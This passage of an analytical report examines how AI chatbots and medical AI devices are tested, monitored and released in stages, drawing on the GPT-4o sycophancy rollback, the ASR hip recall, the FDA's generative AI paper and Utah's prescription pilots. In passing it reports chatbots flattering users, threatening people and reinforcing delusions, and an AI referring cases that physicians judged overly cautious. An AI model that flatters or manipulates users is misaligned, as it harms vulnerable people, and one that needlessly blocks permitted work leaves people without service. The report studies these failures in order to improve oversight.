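Both companies argue that some testing has to happen in public. Microsoft wrote after Bing's first week that improving such a product "can't be done solely in the lab", and Microsoft (2023) later called what it learned from the preview critical to its success. OpenAI says that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone. The speed with which the companies acted after release partly supports their argument. Microsoft withdrew Tay in under a day and limited Bing's sessions after ten days, and OpenAI replaced its update about five days after starting to release it. Microsoft also learned from early users about uses of Bing that it had not planned for. Keeping a product in the laboratory also makes people who would benefit from it wait.

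But these failures were unusually easy to notice. Tay's tweets were public, and screenshots of a chatbot threatening people or praising a soggy cereal cafe are entertaining. Users knew that something was wrong, and their complaints had an audience. Users in India had no such audience when they reported similar behaviour on Microsoft's own forum, and 86 days passed before the company limited Bing's sessions. By then the replies were international news. Public use produced the evidence in both countries, but Microsoft acted quickly only where the press took an interest.

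Users may also fail to recognise a harm. In March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. These people thought the conversations were wonderful, so they had no reason to click thumbs-down. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. The company did not publish its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning until that October.

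Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway, and the reporters could count only the people they heard about. But the cases show that serious harm can coincide with heavy use of a public product for months before its maker measures it.

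The rollback was also quick but incomplete. OpenAI removed the extreme flattery that users had complained about, but Altman described the restored version as too flattering as well. GPT-4o remained the default for another 100 days, until GPT-5 replaced it. The argument for learning in public is therefore convincing for faults that annoy people. But when a harm pleases users or leaves them unable to complain, a public release exposes many people to it, and the developer may learn nothing unless someone is looking for it.

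### Deciding which tests to run

A developer should begin with laboratory tests, because they are inexpensive and expose nobody to harm. It can base them on its own documents, with at least one test for every behaviour its rules forbid and every command users can give. For each test, it should set a limit in advance and block the release if the chatbot exceeds it. To test for sycophancy, testers could write 100 bad plans and present each one twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's. If the chatbot approves of 10 plans presented as a stranger's and 40 presented as the user's, it is flattering users. The developer should repeat this test with all the final changes combined, since each part of the GPT-4o update had looked harmless on its own.

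The developer should then test the chatbot with some real users, including people paid to provoke it and others given no instructions. Someone with the authority to delay the release must read their conversations and complaints. Expanding access gradually then limits how many people encounter the remaining faults.

A developer with an existing product can look for failures that appear only across many conversations by replaying old conversations through the new model, as Williams and colleagues did. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, their method had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. A set of deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, close to chance. They recommend using replay in addition to ordinary tests.

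Replaying old conversations with the new model would probably have exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update if anyone had scored the replies for sycophancy, because the behaviour was common enough for users to notice within two days. Replay is less suited to the crises because the user's messages are already fixed, so it cannot show how someone would react to the new model's flattery or how the conversation would develop over the following week. A company launching its first chatbot also has no old conversations to replay.

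Tests will sometimes disagree, as they did before the April update. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that a company may be weighing hundreds of measurements, and that relying on a few people's impressions over these feels risky. If any objection could stop a release, testers who object to something in every update would block them all. One solution is to turn the objection into a measurement. If experts say that a new model feels too eager to please, the developer can spend a few days collecting replies from the old and new versions and having other people rate them for flattery without knowing which version wrote each reply. A short delay does users little harm, whereas OpenAI's mistake reached a service with 500 million users.

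In August 2026, OpenAI's tests disagreed in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in simulated long conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers, broke the company's rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so these rates are much higher than in normal use. OpenAI found no such increase in tests with real users, and released the model while continuing to monitor it and investigate the difference.

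This decision had a better basis than the one in April 2025 because the tests with users measured harmful replies as well as satisfaction. Whether it was right depends on how many at-risk users those tests included. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as OpenAI has estimated, a week-long test with 10,000 users would include about 15 such users, too few to reveal even a threefold increase in rare failures. Before relying on a low average rate of harmful replies, a developer should count the conversations in which the failure could have occurred and extend the test until there are enough.

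## Learning from the surveillance of medical devices

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it was still investigating a rise in harmful replies about self-harm, and it relied on monitoring to catch any problem. Medical device regulators have worked in a similar way for decades. They let companies sell a device before anyone knows all its harms, but require post-market surveillance, collecting and analysing safety data after the device goes on sale.

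Studies done before a device is sold are usually too small to detect rare harms and too short to detect late ones. *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* describes an artificial hip from the late 1950s with a metal ball and a plastic socket. It performed well after five and ten years, but the plastic more often broke up after about 15 years, longer than any company could have run a trial before selling it. The debris caused inflammation and loosened the implant.

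Many devices also go on sale without any clinical study. In the United States, most moderate-risk devices reach the market through the 510(k) process. The maker only has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, as Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan (2012) explain in *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. If nobody has tested the new device on people, the first people to use it are in effect its test subjects, without the staff, screening or follow-up that a study would provide.

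### How regulators look for harm

A US maker that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury must report this to the FDA, usually within 30 days. It must also report any malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes reports in a database called MAUDE.

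Reports work best when a harm is striking and obviously caused by the device. If an infusion pump catches fire, a single report may be enough to start an investigation. But reports do not show how many people use a device, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate. Forty reports of the same fault would mean 1 in 25 users if 1,000 people had the device, but 1 in 25,000 if a million did. It is also unknown how many people experienced the fault but did not report it. The number of reports can therefore rise because a device has become more dangerous, because it has sold well, or because a news story has prompted more people to report.

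A patient registry records everyone who receives a certain kind of device, which model they received and what happened to them. For artificial hips, the main outcome is revision, a second operation to replace or remove the implant. Because the registry includes patients who do well, its staff can calculate each model's revision rate and compare it with those of competing models.

Registries are slow, because patients have to live with an implant before it can fail. They also cost money to run. Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?*, put the cost of Australia's registry at AU$42.19 million between 1999 and 2022. They estimate that its benefits were worth about ten times as much, mostly because surgeons performed fewer revisions. The estimate is uncertain, because they had to model what would have happened without the registry and at least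 one of them is affiliated with it. But even a fifth of the estimated benefits would exceed the cost.

The FDA can also order a company to run a follow-up study after a device goes on sale. These studies can answer questions that reports and registries do not cover, such as how much metal an implant releases into the blood. But the FDA usually needs a reason for concern first, and the results can take years. The agency ordered studies of metal-on-metal hips in May 2011, nine months after the best-known of these hips had left the market.

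A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a product already on the market. Recalls are a response to harm, not a way to detect it, but researchers often count them because the records are public. Companies start almost all US recalls themselves. The FDA can order one if a company refuses, but rarely does, according to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025).

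| Source of evidence | What it detects well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory and voluntary reports | Striking events with an obvious link to the device | Rates, events nobody reports, and increases in a common problem |
| Patient registry | Differences in failure rates between models | Outcomes the registry does not record, and harms too recent to appear |
| Ordered follow-up study | The answer to a question chosen in advance | Anything nobody thought to ask, and harm before the study begins |
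| Recall records | Faults serious enough for a company to act on | Faults nobody has found, and faults a company corrects without a recall |

### The ASR hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) hip, which had a metal ball and a metal socket, in July 2003. It was sold as a total hip replacement, the ASR XL, and as a resurfacing hip, which preserved more of the patient's thigh bone. Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce (2014) give a history of the case in *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*.

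Both versions reached the European market on the grounds that they were substantially equivalent to existing implants. The FDA never approved the resurfacing version, but it cleared the ASR XL through the 510(k) process. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traced the XL's claims of equivalence back through 95 devices over more than five decades. Each device in such a chain may differ only slightly from the one before, but the differences can add up to a design that no one has tried in patients.

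There was good evidence for at least one other metal-on-metal hip, the Birmingham resurfacing hip. Surgeons had revised only 1 of 440 over an average of 3.3 years. That record did not extend to the ASR, just as the trial of Tessa's scripted version did not cover its generative feature. Researchers later attributed the ASR's failures to a design that wore too quickly and released metal particles into the surrounding tissue.

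| Date | Event | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | DePuy launches the ASR | None |
| 2007 | The Australian registry reports a high revision rate | About 4 years |
| 2008 | Researchers describe problems at UK conferences and in journals | About 5 years |
| 2009 | The registry for England and Wales reports that surgeons had revised 7.5% of ASR resurfacing hips within three years | About 6 years |
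| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws the ASR in Australia | 6 years 5 months |
| April 2010 | The registry for England and Wales reports the ASR to the UK regulator | 6 years 9 months |
| 26 August 2010 | DePuy recalls the ASR worldwide | 7 years 1 month |

A British guideline allowed a revision rate of 10% after ten years, which surgeons commonly read as 1% a year. The DePuy ASR hip had a revision rate of 7.5% after three years, two and a half times that pace. *Assessment of Patients with a DePuy ASR Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacement* quotes Australian five-year revision rates of 10.9% for the ASR resurfacing hip and 4% for all other resurfacing hips. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the ASR's five-year rate at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

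Individual surgeons would have struggled to notice this. At the Australian rates, a surgeon who fitted 20 ASR resurfacing hips would expect about two revisions within five years, compared with about one for 20 other resurfacing hips. A surgeon would not draw a conclusion from one extra failure and had no reason to report it as unusual. The difference was visible in the registries because they pooled thousands of operations.

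The first registry warning about the ASR came about four years into its seven years on the market. Some of this delay was unavoidable for a registry. In one group of patients, 12 implants worked for the first year and then failed within three years, so even perfect first-year records would not have revealed those failures.

A trial could have found the problem with far fewer patients. By the formula for comparing two groups, a trial with about 380 people in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference between revision rates of 7.5% and 3% at three years. A trial that began in 2003 might have detected the problem at about the same time as the Australian registry, but it would have exposed about 380 people to the ASR instead of everyone who received one in those years. The harm was common enough for a fairly small study to detect if the study lasted long enough.

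The other three years passed after the Australian warning, mainly because of how people responded to the data. DePuy at first advised surgeons to change how they positioned the implant. Poor positioning may have contributed to some failures, but surgeons could also position other hip implants badly, and those failed less often. An implant that needs unusually precise surgery is less safe in ordinary use, even if it works well when experts fit it. Wienroth and colleagues also cite reports that DePuy's internal studies warned of engineering problems from 2005 onwards.

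The UK authorities were also slow. The registry's 2009 report listed the ASR as the resurfacing hip with the highest revision rate, but the registry did not report it to the regulator until April 2010. That month the regulator issued an alert about all metal-on-metal hips, without singling out the ASR. Wienroth and colleagues argue that the regulator could have called for a halt to ASR operations in 2009. The British Orthopaedic Association, which represents surgeons, replied that evidence on implants always accumulates slowly. That defence is fair for 2007, when only one registry had reported a problem, but it is weak for late 2009, when a second registry had reported the same problem and published research had proposed a cause.

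DePuy cited "declining demand" when it withdrew the ASR in Australia, so surgeons elsewhere heard a commercial explanation instead of a safety warning. About 93,000 people received an ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, or about 13,000 a year. Even if use had fallen to half that rate by then, more than 4,000 people would have received one in the eight months between the Australian withdrawal and the worldwide recall. DePuy has never accepted that the ASR was defective. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson offered around 8,000 US claimants a settlement estimated at $2.47 billion.

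### Recalls of AI devices

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Most are not generative, and many analyse scans or heart recordings. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices with recall records up to November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, in 182 recall events. There were fewer than 182 separate faults, because a fault that affected several devices was counted once for each. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 events, and delayed or lost function for 44.

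Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This percentage could be misleading, because a device that the FDA cleared only a year ago cannot have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues also report the share of devices that remained free of recalls over time, using a method that accounts for the shorter follow-up of newer devices. On those figures, about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. The risk of a first recall therefore seems highest soon after clearance, which is a good reason to monitor devices most closely then.

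Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those validated on existing patient data and 2.0 for those tested prospectively, on new patients.

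Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was one of the most important drivers of the recalls. The data are consistent with that, and a clinical study can reveal faults that a company then fixes before sale. But companies that choose to run studies may also be more careful in other ways. Lee and colleagues took validation status from FDA summaries, so some companies may have tested a device without the summary mentioning it.

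A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a hazard ratio for recall of 1.39 compared with devices with published studies. The 95% credible interval was 0.84 to 3.52, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. The range includes 1, which would mean no difference.

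The two results conflict less than they seem to, because their intervals overlap and a true ratio of about 2 would fit both. Ren and colleagues also used a statistical method that pulls weak associations towards no effect, which makes false findings less likely but can understate real ones. Because the studies cover mostly the same devices, the second is not an independent check on the first. Missing validation is probably a warning sign, but nobody has a good estimate of how much it adds to the risk.

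Ren and colleagues also found a higher rate of recall among devices that people had used incorrectly. The hazard ratio was 3.33, but the interval, from 0.97 to 10.71, just includes no effect and also allows a tenfold increase. The estimate is based on a few dozen devices at most. It is a reason to investigate misuse of AI devices, but it is too imprecise for a developer to use in a risk calculation. If the association is real, users may not be to blame, since a confusing display can lead many people to make the same mistake.

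Chen and colleagues found that software design was the most common cause of AI device recalls, accounting for 42% of 162. Companies were still investigating the cause of another 23%. Only seven recalls (4%) were attributed to a software change or to poor control of such changes. This small share doesn't show that updates are safe, because a company can often correct a bad update with another update and never call it a recall. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their study excludes such corrections.

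### What recall counts measure

A recall happens only after someone notices a problem, connects it to the device and persuades the company to act. A device that few people use can therefore have a serious fault and no recalls.

In this invented example, two devices have the same fault, which causes 1 failure in 10,000 uses. Users report a tenth of the failures, and each maker investigates after three reports. People use the first device 10,000 times, so its maker can expect 0.1 reports and has less than a 1 in 6,000 chance of receiving three. People use the second device a million times, so its maker can expect 10 reports and will almost certainly receive at least three. Only the second device is likely to appear in the recall records, although the two are equally dangerous per use.

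The strongest association Lee and colleagues found was between recalls and being listed on a stock exchange. Listed companies made 53.2% of the AI devices but accounted for 91.8% of recall events and 98.7% of recalled units. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead these companies to launch products too early. But the analysis did not adjust for sales. Large companies probably sell more of each device, receive more complaints and employ more people to investigate them, which may explain the association. Sales could also account for part of the link between recalls and missing validation, if established companies more often add AI to widely used equipment without running a new study.

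Ren and colleagues found evidence that fits this explanation. Devices flagged by a tool that collects surveillance data had a higher rate of recall (hazard ratio 4.28, interval 1.01 to 13.10). Dangerous devices attract more reports, but reports also help bring about recalls.

Comparisons between types of device have the same weakness. The totals given by Chen and colleagues work out to about 18 recalls per 100 AI devices and about 26 per 100 other 510(k) devices. AI devices are newer on average and have had less time to fail, so the lower rate does not show that they are safer. A fairer comparison would count failures per use among devices that had been on sale for the same length of time.

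A buyer should therefore ask a developer with no recalls how many people use its product and how the company would learn of a failure. A recall can be a good sign if the company found the fault itself and corrected it quickly. The AI devices did not do well by that standard. When the study by Lee and colleagues ended, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

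### The legal position of mental health chatbots

According to GAO, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026. Two companies have advertised that their chatbots have an FDA designation for faster review, but the designation does not mean that the FDA has found them safe or will authorise them. The FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a language model, UpDoc, which received clearance in December 2025. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), UpDoc's language model conducts the conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it and a clinician supervising.

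Chatbots can still reach the public without authorisation, because the FDA regulates products according to their intended use. A chatbot that its maker offers for treating depression is a medical device, but one offered for general conversation or "wellness" may not be, even if many people use it for depression. If a product is not legally a device, its maker does not have to report deaths and injuries to the FDA, and the FDA's recall system does not apply to the product. The records that researchers use to study AI devices therefore barely cover the chatbots that most people use.

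State laws fill a small part of this gap. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on these procedures and the number of referrals they made.

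These reports will have the same weakness as device reports, because the law does not require operators to give the number of users. If an operator reports 50,000 referrals, readers will not know whether that is one for every 20 users or one for every 2,000. A rise could mean that more users are suicidal, that the chatbot has more users, or that its detector has improved. The reports will also count referrals, not injuries, so an operator whose chatbot never recognises that a user is in danger would report zero. Operators could make their figures far more useful by adding the number of active users and the results of checks on the detector.

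### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a possible new approach to generative AI. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft guidance or a policy proposal, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the ideas in it. The law firm Covington warns in its alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years, and notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative AI products count as devices.

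The paper proposes rating a product by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A developer could not lower the rating just by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation. Before sale, the developer would run standard tests and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as shadow deployment, in which the product answers real cases but nobody uses its answers in the patient's care. The tests would cover the finished product, not just the underlying model.

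The most disputed question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA might do so because no test before sale is likely to capture all the behaviour of a product whose outputs vary and whose underlying model can change. For monitoring, the paper suggests repeating the original tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

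Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of people, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring measures the version patients are using and can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics had earlier proposed repeating a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes to an underlying model. The case of Tessa suggests that nightly testing would be an improvement on a single trial.

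However, Innolitics also says that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product after sale even if the FDA does not require it. If so, the exchange gives up some evidence before sale and adds little to what the public would have had anyway. It would be worthwhile only if the FDA required much more monitoring than companies already do, or if the earlier study would have revealed little.

In another response, *Regulating a Moving Target*, the device regulation specialist Lenz (2026) points out that the FDA has offered a similar exchange before, for open questions about a device's effectiveness, but has been reluctant to use it. Lenz adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Citing the evidence on recalls, Lee and colleagues recommended more testing before clearance, or clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. A company already selling a product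 has little reason to hurry a study that might end its sales, and an expiry date would address this weakness in the exchange.

Opinions also differ on who should do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that doctors' and hospital groups want developers to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance. Many hospitals lack the resources to monitor AI tools, according to comments reported by MedTech Dive. A developer has the data and the technical staff, but also a reason to interpret the results favourably, as DePuy did. Outside reviewers with access to the developer's data would reduce that problem.

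The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) represents the view of business. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, because abrupt boundaries would encourage companies to design products to fall just inside a lighter category. It also asks the FDA not to assume that a product is riskier because patients use it directly. It argues that it matters more whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. On that reasoning, a chatbot that advises a suicidal person unsupervised should face some of the strictest requirements. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

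### When monitoring can replace earlier evidence

Chatbots are easier to withdraw than implants. DePuy could stop selling the ASR hip implant, but patients whose implants were failing needed another operation. NEDA removed Tessa in less than a day, and OpenAI replaced its flattering update in less than a week. A developer can therefore accept more uncertainty about a chatbot than about an implant, if it can detect harm quickly and will act on it.

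Fast growth can cancel this advantage. Suppose a chatbot gains 100,000 users a week and seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of them (both figures are invented). If the developer withdraws it after a week, the chatbot will have harmed about 100 people. If the developer takes three years, as long as DePuy took after the first registry warning, the chatbot will have harmed about 15,600. Limiting access to 10,000 users until the first results arrive would keep the expected number of people harmed to about 10.

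Harm from chatbots is harder to detect than harm from hip implants. A hip registry records an outcome for every patient, whether or not anyone suspected a problem with the implant. As Crowell & Moring describe them, none of the three kinds of monitoring in the FDA's paper tracks what happens to users later. Clinicians who review a sample of replies can find bad advice but cannot tell whether anyone followed it, and repeated tests can show that a model has changed but not that its regular users have become more isolated.

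Researchers could build something similar for chatbots by asking many users for permission to link their accounts to their medical records, then comparing rates of hospital treatment for self-harm among users of different products. If 1 person in 1,000 normally needed such treatment each year and one chatbot doubled the rate, the researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Groups of that size would be large for a trial, but they would be a tiny fraction of the users of a service with hundreds of millions.

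The result would be harder to interpret than a revision rate. People choose their own chatbot, so one that attracted people already in distress would look more dangerous than it was. Many people also use several chatbots, or use them anonymously. The researchers could reduce, but not remove, the first problem by recording each person's history of self-harm at the start. The comparison would still be more informative than a count of complaints.

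A registry protects people only if somebody has to act on its results. Almost two years before the discussion paper appeared, the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) asked the FDA to set thresholds for suspending generative AI devices and procedures for promptly removing unsafe ones. In the 2009 report for England and Wales, the ASR's revision rate was more than twice the benchmark. If a threshold had required the regulator to suspend any implant with a rate that high, ASR operations in the UK would have stopped about a year earlier.

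## Withdrawing supervision in stages and auditing what follows

In a staged release, a developer widens access or reduces supervision in steps, continuing only if the results of the last step were good enough. It can set itself limits for stopping as it removes the protections of a study, much as a regulator can set a failure rate at which surgeons must stop using an implant. NEDA did not release Tessa this way, because the launch brought in new users and ended the monthly review at the same time.

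### Removing one study condition at a time

The developer lists the study protections that are still in place, such as staff who read conversations, screening at entry and a daily time limit. It then removes them one at a time, so that if failures increase, it knows which change to reverse. It can also choose at random which users lose each protection first. If failures rise only among those users, the missing protection, rather than a news story that brought in more distressed people, is probably the cause.

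Staff who approve each reply before the user sees it both prevent harmful errors and count them, and a developer can withdraw these functions separately. If staff read every reply the next morning instead, errors start reaching users, but the developer still learns about them. A developer that goes straight from approving every reply to reading a small sample loses the protection and most of the information at the same time.

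For a mental health chatbot that began in a closely supervised trial, the steps could be:

| Change | What stays in place | What the results could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read every conversation the next morning instead of live | Screening, daily time limit | Harm that staff had prevented by stepping in |
| Staff read only flagged conversations and a random sample | Screening, daily time limit | Failures that the automatic detector misses |
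| People whom the study excluded may join | Daily time limit, and live reading for the new group | Failures that mainly affect people at risk |
| The daily time limit ends | Flagging and sampling, with extra long conversations | Failures late in conversations, and signs of dependence |

People at risk should start under the closest supervision, even if other users no longer have it, because the earlier results come from people unlike them. The developer can then withdraw supervision in the same steps as before, keeping a separate count for the new group.

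### Deciding when to advance and when to go back

Before each step, the developer should write down which results would allow the next step and which would require undoing this one. A team that waits to set these criteria until the results are in, with a launch date approaching, can usually find a reason to go ahead.

Suppose the developer wants fewer than 1% of cases to contain a serious error, and will move to the next stage only after a run of cases with none. The table shows a system's chance of passing at different true error rates.

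| True error rate | Run of 100 cases | Run of 300 cases | Run of 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 1% |
| 3% | 5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A run of 100 cases is too short for this limit, because a system with a 1% error rate would pass more than a third of the time. That system would almost always fail a run of 500, but so would 39% of systems with a 0.1% error rate. If a system fails, its developer should find and fix the fault before starting another run. Without a fix, a system with a 5% chance of passing any one run has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

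The developer could restore the previous level of review after two serious errors in the last 300 cases reviewed. If the true error rate rose to 1%, 300 cases would include at least two errors about 80% of the time, compared with about 4% of the time if the rate stayed at 0.1%. However, a developer that reviews 50 cases a week and applies the rule all year would have roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Restoring the earlier level should therefore take little extra work, such as a few weeks of additional review. The developer should return to full supervision at once after a death or serious injury that the product may have caused.

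Returning to an earlier stage can also be temporary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a long-running model in 2026 after problems that its tests had missed, then restored limited access.

The count of cases must restart when the system changes in a way that could affect its errors. A new underlying language model requires a restart, but correcting a spelling mistake in a menu does not. If 400 of 500 error-free cases came from an older version, the new version has only 100, and its error rate could be as high as 3% instead of 0.6%. A developer that reviews 50 cases a week needs six weeks to reach 300, so if it changes the model every month, it will never finish. It would have to update less often or pay for more review.

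### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health assesses patients with acne and issues their first prescription. The AI may prescribe only topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physician review loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

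The Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* differs in some details. Two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move on only after the AI and the physicians have agreed in at least 95% of "hundreds of cases" and the AI has missed no hard stops. A hard stop is a rule that makes the software block a case or pass it to a doctor, for example because the patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne. The last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions, whereas Bruce describes a weekly sample. Neither Nolla nor the state appears to have published results by early December 2026.

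If reviewers find no errors in the first 100 patients, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. No errors in 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%, provided the software stayed the same throughout. If Nolla changed it after the 300th patient, only the last 200 would count, and the limit would be 1.5%. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any amendment to Nolla's proposal and safety protocol. The state could therefore restart the count, at least when a software change also changes the protocol.

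The 95% condition is looser than a requirement of no errors. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet it, even though the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. Some disagreements are harmless, because two competent doctors may prefer different creams.

Missed hard stops are more serious, and the first patients may provide little evidence about them. If only 5 of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Testers can gather more evidence by posing as patients who should trigger each rule, a few hundred times if necessary. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, independent firms and academic organizations will stress-test the safeguards. However, if a real patient does not mention that she is pregnant, neither the software nor a physician who reads the same answers can stop the prescription.

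Having a physician review every decision afterwards, between the 100th patient and the 500th, is a sensible intermediate step, although errors can reach patients before the review. If the review comes a week later, a wrong acne cream will usually have done limited harm, but a week is far too long for someone in a suicidal crisis.

In the last stage, the chance of finding a problem depends on how many prescriptions physicians check. If they check 50 a week and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong, the chance that one week's sample includes at least one error is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. After six weeks, they would have checked 300, and the chance that the sample included at least one error would be about 95%. If the AI issued 500 prescriptions a week, about 30 wrong ones would have gone out by then.

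A monthly audit of 10% gives very different protection depending on how busy the service is:

| Prescriptions per month | Number checked | Wrong prescriptions, at a 1% error rate | Chance that the audit includes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 99% |

A better rule would be to check 10% of each month's prescriptions or 300, whichever is more, and all of them in months with fewer than 300.

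Utah has a clear stopping rule for the worst cases. Companies must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The state also says a company cannot advance if it misses a benchmark. But its public description doesn't specify what rate of lesser errors would restore full review, so a gradual rise in minor mistakes might not trigger any response. The rule also depends on someone learning of the event, and a patient with a bad rash may stop using the cream without telling anyone.

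### Results from Utah's prescription refills

Results are available from an earlier pilot in Utah, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months, when a physician reviewed every decision. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended.

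An agreement rate of 91% would fail the 95% standard that Utah later set for the acne pilot, and 97% would pass, so it matters which figure a company agrees to use before it starts. The 91% figure is fairer because the second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved. That extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A balanced check would also have sent some approved renewals to a second physician.

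The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical board, presents the result more favourably, reporting that physician reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not measure what happened to patients. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not notice a side effect it had failed to ask about. They also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

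The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If the AI approved all the cases that physicians thought it had referred unnecessarily, these would make up about one in nine of its approvals. The published agreement rates do not cover these cases, because the AI had referred them as too doubtful to approve. Doctronic should therefore restart its count after such a change.

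Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, an average of fewer than two per drug, before it could apply for the next phase. The state has since corrected this weakness by requiring 250 in each group of medications, so a good record with blood pressure tablets no longer helps an antidepressant to advance. If physicians find no errors in a group's 250 prescriptions, the upper limit on that group's error rate is 1.2%.

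In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every refill. That was a good reason not to stop the pilot immediately, but it did not address the board's concern about the later stage, when refills would be issued without a physician approving each one. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

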